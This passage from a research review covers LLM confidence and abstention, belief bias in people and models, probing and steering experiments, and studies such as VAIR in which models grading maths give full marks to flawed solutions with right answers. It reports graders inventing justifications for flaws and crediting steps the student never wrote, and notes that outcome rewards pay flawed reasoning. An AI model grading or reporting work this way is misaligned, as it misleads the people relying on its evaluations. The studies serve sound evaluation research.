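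Invented evidence can have a similar effect. In an experiment from *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), seven models could commit to predictions about cryptocurrency events whose outcomes were unknowable. They never committed when they saw no market indicators, but committed in 32% of decisions with four indicators and 50% with seven. Their reported advantage also rose. The indicators made the models more ready to commit without making them more likely to be right, but the models may have treated them as real evidence.

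### Weak points of the experiment

Log-probability confidence is an imperfect measure of the evidence for an answer. This may not matter much in models that answer directly. If stated confidence drew on a lot of evidence that log-probabilities missed, the part of it that log-probabilities don't explain should have predicted correctness, and it didn't.

The problem is more serious in reasoning models. By the end of its trace, a model has usually settled on an answer, so the answer's probability is close to 1 regardless of any earlier doubts. For two of the question sets, Kumaran therefore cut each trace off at 95% of its length, asked for the model's current answer and used the probabilities at that point. Even so, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where both measures were available.

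In these combinations, Kumaran controlled for both log-probability confidence and whether the answer was right. Stated confidence kept a median of about 87% of its power to predict abstention. But controlling for actual correctness doesn't remove a model's estimate of correctness. In the example with confidences of 60% and 80%, the residual confidence would still predict abstention perfectly, because the model withholds all its 60% answers, right or wrong.

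The abstention task is also artificial, since no real user saw the answers and mistakes had no consequences. The main prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the factual questions with this warning and 35% without it. The decision-truth gap was about as large with either prompt, so the wording seems to have affected how often models abstained more than it affected which measure predicted abstention.

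### The decision inside Gemma 4

Kumaran also trained linear probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model received the request to commit or abstain. Earlier experiments on Gemma 3 had found stored information about confidence at this position. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 (1 would mean the same direction).

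The difference between the two AUROCs is partly to be expected. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so its decision depended only on the model and the prompt. Whether an answer is right also depends on facts the model may not have learned.

A probe at the end of the question, before the answer options, predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. Kumaran concluded that the signal emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer. But the model also reads the options between these two points. In Gemma 3, Kumaran and colleagues could partly predict stated confidence from activations after the options but before the answer, so some of the signal may come from the options.

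A probe trained to detect right answers may also detect a model's persistence in an answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on models' first answers and followed its output as a user repeated the question, agreed or objected. In Qwen2.5-7B, the output rose both when a wrong answer stayed wrong and when it changed to the right one. Tran concluded that the output tracked persistence rather than truth. Stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy didn't. The probe result had some support in Llama-3-8B but did not hold on new questions in four other models, so the signal that tracks commitment may depend on the model and the task.

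Kumaran used steering to test whether information about stated confidence in Gemma 4 affects its decision to answer or abstain. The direction for stated confidence overlapped with the one for log-probability confidence, so Kumaran removed the overlap before steering. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. This suggests that something specific to stated confidence can influence the decision. Steering with the part specific to log-probability confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so stated confidence is not the only influence. The evidence comes from a single model because the two directions were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

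### Committing to an answer during reasoning

Reasoning models face a more natural version of this decision. When a model reaches a possible answer, it can stop, or write something like "Wait" and check its work. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it typically proposed that answer several times before stopping.

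After each proposal, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the difference in activations between high and low ratings as a direction, and then steered the model along it at a proposal without asking for a rating. In Olmo 3, steering towards high confidence lowered the probability that the next word would be a word such as "Wait" by 22 percentage points, while steering towards low confidence raised it by 36. When the researchers kept steering towards high confidence for the rest of the trace, the three models made about four fewer proposals on average, with little loss of accuracy.

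These results link stated confidence to commitment without an artificial abstention prompt, but they suggest the two differ. The researchers built another direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It changed the probability of backtracking about as much, but changed stated confidence far less. If stated confidence were simply readiness to commit, this direction should have changed it a lot. Without steering, the correlation between a model's rating and whether it stopped was only 0.15.

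### Is stated confidence a richer evaluation?

The earlier experiments on Gemma 3 suggested that stated confidence is a richer evaluation of the answer than log-probabilities, but they didn't establish whether what it adds helps identify wrong answers. Kumaran's multiple-choice experiment is a fairer test because its log-probability measure also accounts for the other options. In models that answered directly, the part of stated confidence that this measure couldn't explain did not help identify wrong answers.

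This weakens the claim that stated confidence is a richer evaluation of the answer. It contains more than log-probability confidence, but in these models the extra part doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues had suggested that models can detect errors using information beyond their output probabilities, partly because stated confidence predicted abstention independently of those probabilities. The residual analysis shows that the extra part can predict abstention without helping to detect errors.

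The claim has better support in reasoning models. When Qwen 3 reasoned about ten-option exam questions, its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.7, compared with 0.54 for log-probability confidence. Stated confidence must have included information about correctness that the probabilities missed, possibly from the reasoning trace.

### Readiness to commit is a third quantity

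Readiness to commit differs from result confidence because it depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores zero. If the probability of being right is p, answering gains p − (1 − p)λ points on average. This is positive when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

Someone who is 80% confident should answer if a mistake loses one point, because the threshold for answering is 50%, but abstain if it loses ten, because the threshold rises to 91%. Their confidence is the same in both cases.

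Models often fail to make this adjustment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. Neither the models' stated confidence nor how often they abstained changed much. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 points or more, ten models answered or abstained as their stated confidence implied in only 12% to 62% of cases. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

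These results are compatible with a large decision-truth gap. AUROC measures which answers a model withholds, not how many, so a model can withhold its least confident answers without withholding more as the penalty rises. In the earlier study, GPT-4o abstained more when the prompt gave the threshold. Working out a threshold from a penalty may be harder than applying a given one, although the two studies used different models and questions.

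Readiness to stand by an answer also differs from a judgment of the reasoning behind it. When Ana's two mistakes cancel out and she gets £21, a friend who has checked the bill can be certain of the answer and ready to stand by it, but still judge her reasoning unsound. A doctor may judge a line of reasoning sound but withhold a diagnosis because a mistake would be dangerous. The reasoning models in Kumaran's experiment saw their traces but were asked only about their answers, and the experiment did not compare sound traces with flawed ones. When reasoning goes well, certainty about the answer, readiness to stand by it and the rating of the reasoning will usually all be high. A model's rating of its own reasoning could therefore reflect its readiness to stand by the answer, even if it is asked only about the steps.

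## Valid arguments and believable conclusions in people and models

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, which depends only on the argument's form. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give an example of a valid argument with a false conclusion:

- All canines are cats.
- All canines are dogs.
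- Therefore, some dogs are cats.

If both premises were true, every canine would be both a cat and a dog, so some dogs would have to be cats. Another of their examples is invalid but has a true conclusion:

- No dogs are cats.
- No canines are cats.
- Therefore, some dogs are canines.

Replacing "canines" with "goldfish" keeps both premises true but makes the conclusion "some dogs are goldfish," which is false, so the premises don't guarantee the conclusion.

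Syllogisms like these are useful for studying process judgments because their premises can be false, so sound reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, which doesn't happen in ordinary maths solutions. The whole argument is also visible, so the truth of the conclusion shouldn't affect how the reasoning is judged.

### Belief bias in people

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students four problems each. Each problem was a passage of about 80 words, written like a news article and containing two premises. Students had to assume the passage was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed.

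The valid problems had the form "No A are B. Some C are B. Therefore, some C are not A." The invalid ones had the same premises but concluded that some A are not C. Swapping the terms changed whether a conclusion was believable. For example, a separate group of people found it easy to believe that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but much harder to believe that some cigarettes are not addictive.

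The table shows how often people accepted each type of conclusion in this experiment and two later ones.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions just as often when the conclusions didn't follow from the premises as when they did. Students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% when the two conflicted. The second experiment showed that the news article didn't cause these errors, since people who saw only the premises performed similarly. In the third, the instructions stressed answering "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed, but students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments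 with believable conclusions.

Some participants thought aloud as they worked. Those who mentioned only the conclusion showed the most bias. Those who began with the premises still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so belief bias affects even people who are trying to reason. The 54% figure comes from only about 20 problems.

A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, and people might reject the argument for that reason. Evans and colleagues doubted that this was the main reason people rejected such arguments, because participants who reasoned from the premises accepted 70% of them.

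### Why believable conclusions seem to follow

Belief had a larger effect on invalid arguments than on valid ones, and most theories try to explain this difference. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two of them. One is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The thinking-aloud records offer little support for this theory. Participants went on from the conclusion to the premises on 31% of problems with unbelievable conclusions and 27% of those with believable ones, a difference too small to explain the results.

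According to the misinterpreted necessity account, people don't fully understand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The invalid conclusions in the experiments were consistent with the premises but didn't follow from them. Someone who sees that a conclusion could be true may then accept or reject it based on whether they find it believable.

Both theories imply that people are better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions are unbelievable. A rival explanation, response bias, is that people accept an argument if its apparent strength exceeds some threshold. A believable conclusion would lower the threshold without affecting how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

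Acceptance rates alone can mislead on this point. Suppose the apparent strength of invalid arguments averages 0 and that of valid ones averages 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold for acceptance is −0.5 when conclusions are believable, people accept 93% of the valid arguments and 69% of the invalid ones, a gap of 24 percentage points. If the threshold is 1 when conclusions are unbelievable, they accept 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points. The higher threshold alone produces the wider gap, which could be mistaken for better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions.

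Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, tested whether the believability of a conclusion affects how well people distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. They used data from 22 studies in which 993 people rated their confidence that arguments were valid. Valid and invalid arguments differed in apparent strength by 0.62 standard deviations when the conclusions were believable and by 0.67 when they were unbelievable. The data favoured a negligible difference between these two conditions by about seven to one. The average may hide differences between people, since in some of the researchers' earlier work participants with high cognitive ability distinguished valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusions were unbelievable.

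Believability might also make an argument seem stronger instead of lowering the threshold for accepting it. These possibilities are hard to tell apart when everyone judges both believable and unbelievable conclusions, so Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, had one group judge believable conclusions and another judge unbelievable ones. They expected the threshold to differ between the groups only if response bias was the right explanation, and it did differ.

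If response bias is the main cause, people can still mostly tell whether an argument follows, and belief affects how much support they require before they say "yes". Their answers then combine separate information about validity and believability, and a single yes-or-no answer can't show that the two are separate.

People's confidence also hints at this separation. They are less confident when logic and belief conflict, even if they then give the wrong answer, and the conflict in the bat-and-ball problem has a similar effect. Some psychologists infer that people sense the logic automatically. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* calls this inference controversial, and people could also be responding to a conflict between cues that have nothing to do with logic.

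### Content effects in language models

Researchers who study language models usually use the term "content effects" for any influence of a problem's subject matter on reasoning that should depend only on form. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated these effects in models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. They tested models and people on the same syllogisms, which they wrote for the study so that the models could not have seen them in training. Models and people were both more accurate when valid arguments had true conclusions and invalid arguments had false ones, and the syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for models.

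Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the effect in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 possible pairs of premise types and ten sets of related terms, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half had a plausible conclusion (one that is true in the real world) and half an implausible one. About 42% were valid. The models judged each argument in a zero-shot condition, where they replied only "valid" or "invalid", and in one where they wrote out their reasoning first.

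The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B was right when it answered immediately.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

To measure the content effect, the researchers calculated how much a plausible conclusion helped on valid arguments and how much an implausible one helped on invalid arguments, and averaged the two. If A is accuracy,

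content effect = ½ × [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences are 1.000 − 0.609 = 0.391 and 0.980 − 0.675 = 0.305, so the content effect is 0.348. A value of 0 would mean plausibility made no difference on average, and a value of 1 would mean it entirely determined the verdicts. By the same formula, the people in Evans and colleagues' experiments had content effects of about 0.4 to 0.65, although they judged different arguments.

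Validity also affected the model's judgments. Among arguments with implausible conclusions, it accepted 61% of the valid ones and 2% of the invalid ones.

When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning, its overall accuracy rose from 81.6% to 94.6% and its content effect fell to 0.096. It still made the most mistakes on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, which it judged correctly 87% of the time. Such arguments are the closest match to flawed maths solutions with right answers, which also mislead models. Across the ten models, content effects ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without written reasoning and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it. The effect shrank in every model except Qwen3-32B, where it was already small and stayed the same.

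The effect is much smaller in stronger models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models were more accurate when a conclusion's validity matched its believability, but the difference ranged from 47 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B to about one point in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B. Size alone doesn't explain this range, since Llama 3.3 70B is much larger than Llama 3.2 3B and still had a difference of 32 points.

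### Directions for validity and plausibility

A model could show a content effect because it doesn't represent validity and uses plausibility instead, or because it represents both but fails to separate them. To investigate, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the last token before its verdict. They then computed a direction for validity in each layer by subtracting the average activation for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid.

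For plausibility, the models judged 1,056 conclusions as true or false without seeing any premises. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for conclusions the model called false from the average for those it called true.

Steering confirmed that both directions affect the model's verdicts. The researchers added the validity direction when the model would have answered "invalid" and subtracted it when the model would have answered "valid". This reversed nearly every verdict when applied in late layers, but almost none in early layers. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgments of truth.

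The researchers examined two models most closely, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. In the layers where steering worked well, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64 in these models. For comparison, the researchers built directions for whether a request was harmless and for whether one term was broader than another. Their cosine similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

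With a similarity of 0.64, the validity and plausibility directions still differ considerably. The angle between them is about 50 degrees, and a validity direction of length 1 would have a component of length 0.77 at right angles to plausibility.

The researchers also applied each direction during the other task. The plausibility direction reversed many of a model's verdicts on validity, and the validity direction likewise reversed judgments of truth. In nine of the ten models, at least one layer had a direction that reversed more than 75% of verdicts on the other task. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, the highest rate was about 50%.

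### How to interpret the overlap

Part of the overlap could come from how the researchers built the validity direction. They sorted arguments by the model's verdicts rather than the correct answers, and those verdicts were biased. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies imply that about two-thirds of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with under 40% of those it called invalid. Subtracting one average from the other would therefore pick up some plausibility even if the model represented the two concepts separately. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap was about as large when the models wrote out their reasoning, even though their verdicts were then much less biased.

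Alternatively, both directions may include a general signal of approval. "Valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts on a claim, and the researchers read the activations just before the model gave its answer. The comparison with harmlessness counts against a signal shared by every favourable answer, but judgments of correctness could still share one. A stricter comparison would have used a direction for whether a sum is right or a sentence is grammatical.

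Reversing verdicts also doesn't show that plausibility interferes with the model's analysis of the argument, because plausibility may only lower the threshold for answering "valid", as response bias does in people. To test this, researchers could steer with the plausibility direction at moderate strength and check whether the model separates valid from invalid arguments as well as it does without steering.

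There is some evidence that the overlap matters for behaviour. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger where the directions were more similar, by about 0.056 for each 0.1 increase in similarity, though with a wide margin of error. At the same similarity, the content effect was 0.188 larger when models answered without written reasoning, so the overlap explains only part of the variation.

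### Reducing the bias by steering

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the concepts. They averaged a model's activations over the whole validity task and subtracted its average over the plausibility task to get a debiasing vector. They multiplied this vector by 1.5 and added it at layer 43 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B while the model judged arguments without writing out its reasoning. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

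These figures imply that steering improved accuracy when validity and plausibility conflicted but reduced it when they agreed. Before steering, the model was right 99% of the time when they agreed and 64% when they conflicted. Afterwards, the figures must have been about 86% and 79%. The vector removed most of the influence of plausibility, including where it had helped, but barely improved the model's overall accuracy in judging validity. The researchers also chose the layer and multiplier that worked well, so this may be close to the best the method can do.

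In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that models don't fully use the information they have about validity. They trained linear probes on eight small models and found that information about both validity and plausibility peaked about three-quarters of the way through the layers. They then steered the models with the difference between activations that led to correct verdicts and those that led to biased ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, this roughly halved the content effect and raised accuracy from 78% to 85%.

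Steering every argument in the same way did not help all the models, so the researchers developed a method that adapts to each argument:

1. They stored the model's activations for a set of arguments that they had labelled as valid or invalid.
2. For a new argument, they found the stored activations most similar to the model's current ones.
3. They steered the model one way if most of these came from valid arguments, and the other way if most came from invalid ones.

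This raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, so the activations must have contained information that could have led to better verdicts than the model gave. The source of that information is less certain. The researchers generated their arguments from fixed templates, so similar activations may sometimes have reflected a shared pattern of words instead of validity.

These experiments support the view that models represent validity and plausibility as distinct but overlapping concepts, and that the overlap affects their verdicts. Researchers can read both from a model's activations and reduce the influence of one on the other. A model that judged only plausibility would not have rejected 98% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions while accepting most of the valid ones.

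### Written reasoning and a model's own arguments

Written reasoning reduced the content effect in almost every model, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant change in the similarity of the two directions, and steering across tasks still worked. Overlapping directions are therefore not enough to bias a model's verdicts.

One explanation is that written reasoning gives the model stronger evidence about validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the activations for "valid" and "invalid" verdicts formed much clearer groups after written reasoning, with fewer arguments near the boundary. A small effect of plausibility can change the verdict only when an argument is near that boundary. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they recorded activations only at the end of the reasoning, so the results don't show how the signals develop during it.

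They also did not test why the concepts overlap. They suggest that most valid arguments in the training text have true premises, so models seldom see a valid argument for a false conclusion. If so, training on more valid arguments for false conclusions should reduce the overlap.

In all these experiments, the models judged arguments that someone else had written. Even when a model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers asked whether the given argument was valid, not whether the model's own reasoning was sound. Plausibility also differs from result confidence, because a model can be sure that "some dogs are cats" is false and equally sure that "valid" is the right answer.

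A model may be less impartial when it judges its own work. Experimenters can pair a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, but a model rarely reaches a conclusion it would rate as implausible. The plausibility of its conclusion will therefore usually incline it to approve its solution, whether or not the steps are valid.

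## How a right answer hides flawed reasoning from a model

A flawed maths solution that ends in the right answer is the equivalent of an invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion. A model that can solve the problem itself can check the answer without evaluating the steps. Sun and colleagues built a dataset that removes this shortcut and tested models and people on it.

### Flawed solutions with right answers

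The Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset, or VAIR, contains 1,001 maths problems with solutions, ranging from primary-school word problems to competition questions. The researchers took sound solutions and added one of four flaws to each without changing the answer. They then checked every item by hand.

| Flaw | What the researchers did | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | Removed a fact from the problem but not from the solution | 258 |
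| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had a model write a solution that asserts the answer instead of deriving it | 256 |

In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the question is how many trucks he has. The circular solution correctly concludes that the number must be 20, but it relies on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" instead of dividing 60 by 3.

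Two control sets, each with 861 solutions, pair sound reasoning with right answers and flawed reasoning with wrong ones. Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted any mark below 3 as detecting a flaw. The researchers instructed models to grade strictly on the reasoning and gave them six worked examples, including a shuffled solution that earned 1 and a solution with invented premises that earned 0.

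### Nine models and 195 people

The table shows how often people and models solved the problems and graded the solutions correctly.

| | Solving the problem | Sound reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | Flawed reasoning, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 people | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Nine models | 94.7% or more | 90.5% or more | 97.4% or more | 25.2% to 83.4% |

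OpenAI's o1 scored 25.2% when grading flawed solutions with right answers, GPT 5 scored 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Most models detected circular reasoning, many missed shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. Models wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving the problems, whereas people took less time to grade than to solve.

The scores for people and models are not directly comparable, because people graded only primary-school problems, while models also graded harder ones and did worse on them. The scores also depend on how readily a grader takes off marks. People marked down 17% of the sound solutions, and the models marked down 3% to 10%.

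The bell-curve calculation used for belief bias can correct for this. If the apparent quality of sound and flawed solutions has the same spread, the two averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart based on people's marks, 1.4 to 1.9 based on GPT 5's, and 2.3 to 2.8 based on Claude Fable 5's. By this measure, GPT 5 separated sound from flawed reasoning about as well as people did, despite its much lower score.

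People detected flaws 6 percentage points less often when the answer was right, while every model's detection rate fell by at least 14 points. Some of that drop may come from the kind of flaw. The wrong-answer solutions contain ordinary mistakes, such as slips in arithmetic or a wrong formula, which may be easier to spot than a missing step. Sun and colleagues ruled out differences in writing style by generating 240 more wrong-answer solutions in the style of the originals. Five models still detected 89% to 99.6% of the flaws in these, but the flaws still differed in kind from those in the right-answer solutions.

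People were also close to chance on missing steps, and some of the labels are debatable. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop and concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart, without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 gave it full marks, as many teachers might, on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction without writing it down.

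Shuffled solutions are better evidence of a failure because the instructions showed that shuffling should lose marks. GPT-5.4 described the order of one solution's steps as "somewhat scrambled" but still gave the solution a 3.

### How models excuse the steps

To find out how models reach these verdicts, Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the models' reasoning traces. Models often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. They then either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and made up a justification for it. These justifications largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. The researchers call this tendency answer confirmation bias.

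Models can also excuse a flaw without solving the problem first. GPT 6 Astra went through the solution about Jeff's trucks step by step and gave it full marks. It dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary wording and credited the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student never wrote. This reading was generous but had some basis, since the solution does mention that 20 and its double make 60.

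The classifications are only a rough guide. They matched the researchers' own labels in about three-quarters of 100 traces. The classifier's instructions also defined independent solving as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, so part of the link between solving and missing flaws comes from that definition. For the closed models, the classifier received only summaries of the traces.

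Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested whether telling models the answer makes them worse at finding errors, as we would expect if knowing the answer makes them check steps less carefully. Across four models and three types of error, being told the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and helped very slightly in the other. This may be because the models could already work out many of the answers. They were also asked about individual steps instead of the whole solution, which may have focused them on the reasoning.

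### Probing for the flaw

A model that accepts a flawed solution may still encode the flaw in its activations. Sun and colleagues looked for this information in four open models (GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3) that graded solutions only as correct or incorrect. They recorded activations at the last token of each solution, before the model began its evaluation.

The researchers trained a linear probe to separate sound solutions that the model accepted from flawed solutions that it rejected. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was 89% accurate on new solutions of these two kinds. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, the probe's accuracy fell below 50%, so it classified most of them as sound. They concluded that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

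This conclusion doesn't follow, because the model's verdict was correct on every solution used to train the probe. A probe that detected the model's upcoming verdict instead of the soundness of the reasoning would have done equally well on those solutions. It would also have classified the accepted flawed solutions as sound, much as the real probe did.

The flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B rejected also had different types of flaw from those it accepted. It rejected 94% of circular solutions but only 23% of shuffled ones. At its reported rates, circular reasoning and missing premises account for about 73% of the flawed solutions it rejected, while shuffled and missing steps account for about 77% of those it accepted. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise features such as the pompous style of the circular solutions, which don't help detect a missing step.

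Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on all the solutions, including the flawed ones that the model accepted, so it could no longer succeed in training just by detecting the model's verdict. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was still near chance on the accepted flawed solutions, but the results varied greatly with the type of flaw. The table shows what percentage of flawed solutions each model rejected and what percentage the probe detected.

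| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: model | GPT-oss-20B: probe | Qwen3-4B: model | Qwen3-4B: probe | Qwen3-235B: model | Qwen3-235B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94% | 97% | 88% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Missing premises | 68% | 66% | 63% | 68% | 73% | 78% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 23% | 84% | 17% | 84% | 50% | 93% |
| Missing reasoning | 41% | 57% | 14% | 66% | 38% | 70% |

GPT-oss-20B accepted 77 of every 100 shuffled solutions. Even if the probe detected all 23 that the model rejected, it must also have detected at least 61 of the 77, or 79%. The same calculation gives minimums of 81% for Qwen3-4B and 85% for Qwen3-235B. The near-chance average for GPT-oss-20B therefore probably combines good results on shuffled solutions with poor results on other flaws.

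This is good evidence that the models had information about shuffled steps that they did not use in their verdicts, but weaker evidence that they represented the reasoning as unsound. A probe could detect shuffling from the text alone, for example because a number appears before the step that calculates it, and the researchers did not compare the probe with a classifier given only the words. The percentages also cover only flawed solutions, so a probe that tended to classify all solutions as flawed would score well.

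The researchers also tracked the signal while the models wrote their evaluations, using probes trained at ten points in the trace. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B later accepted, the estimated probability that the reasoning was valid began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the right answer gradually overriding the model's representation of the reasoning. But they again trained the probes only on cases where the model's verdict was right, and the model judged every solution in this group "correct", so a probe that detected the forming verdict would show the same rise.

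### Changing the answer inside the model

To test whether the answer affects the verdict, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the models had accepted and added one to each whole-number answer. They recorded the activations at the wrong answer and patched them into the model's run on the original solution. Patching every layer changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect", depending on the model. Patching only the layer where the probe worked best changed 14% to 47%. When all layers were patched, the probe's estimate fell during the evaluation instead of rising, and the models excused fewer flaws.

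These results show that the answer affects the verdict, but not that a right answer had been hiding the flaw. A model should reject a solution with a wrong answer even if it hasn't noticed a flaw in the steps. In one example, GPT-oss-20B accepted a circular solution to an algebra problem. After patching, it worked through the algebra, found a coefficient of 22 that should have been 21, and rejected the solution for that reason. Applying the same patch to sound solutions would show how much of the effect comes from models rejecting wrong answers.

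When the researchers replaced the correct answers in the text with wrong ones, Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of these solutions, even though their reasoning was also flawed. Answer confirmation can't explain these errors, because the model would have rejected the solutions if it had solved the problems correctly and compared answers.

### How often right answers rest on flawed steps

The VAIR solutions are artificial, but models also produce right answers with flawed reasoning of their own. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) examines 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on maths, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. The reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral-7B's right answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. Advani gives the example of a model that calculates 15% of 80 by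 multiplying 80 by 0.2 and writes 12, which is the right answer. The product is 16, so the model's two mistakes cancel out, as Ana's did.

Three language models scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A trace counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. A trace with one wrong step out of four therefore counts as flawed (0.75), as does a two-step trace with one partly flawed step. A trace with one wrong step out of six does not (0.83), even if all the other steps depend on the wrong one.

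Other studies report lower rates. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of solutions with right answers from three models. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 26% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All these rates depend on language models as judges, which can also be too strict. *FAPO* found that many judges penalised trivial faults, such as leaving a fraction unsimplified.

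*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies six ways in which flawed reasoning led to a right answer, based on human examination of solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
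| Overgeneralisation | Testing three values of n and concluding that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Suddenly writing the right answer after confused working | 21 |
| Unproven assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the size of x | 15 |

Miracle steps suggest that a model can sometimes get the right answer without the reasoning. When the researchers made the model answer immediately, the right answer was among its 64 most probable candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They suspect the model had memorised some of the answers, though they found only a correlation.

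Larger models made such errors too. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions on which all of the small model's right answers had rested on flawed reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 also rested on flawed reasoning. Because the questions were selected this way, the rates would be lower on ordinary problems.

### Rewards for right answers

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to high rewards. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a flawed solution with the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

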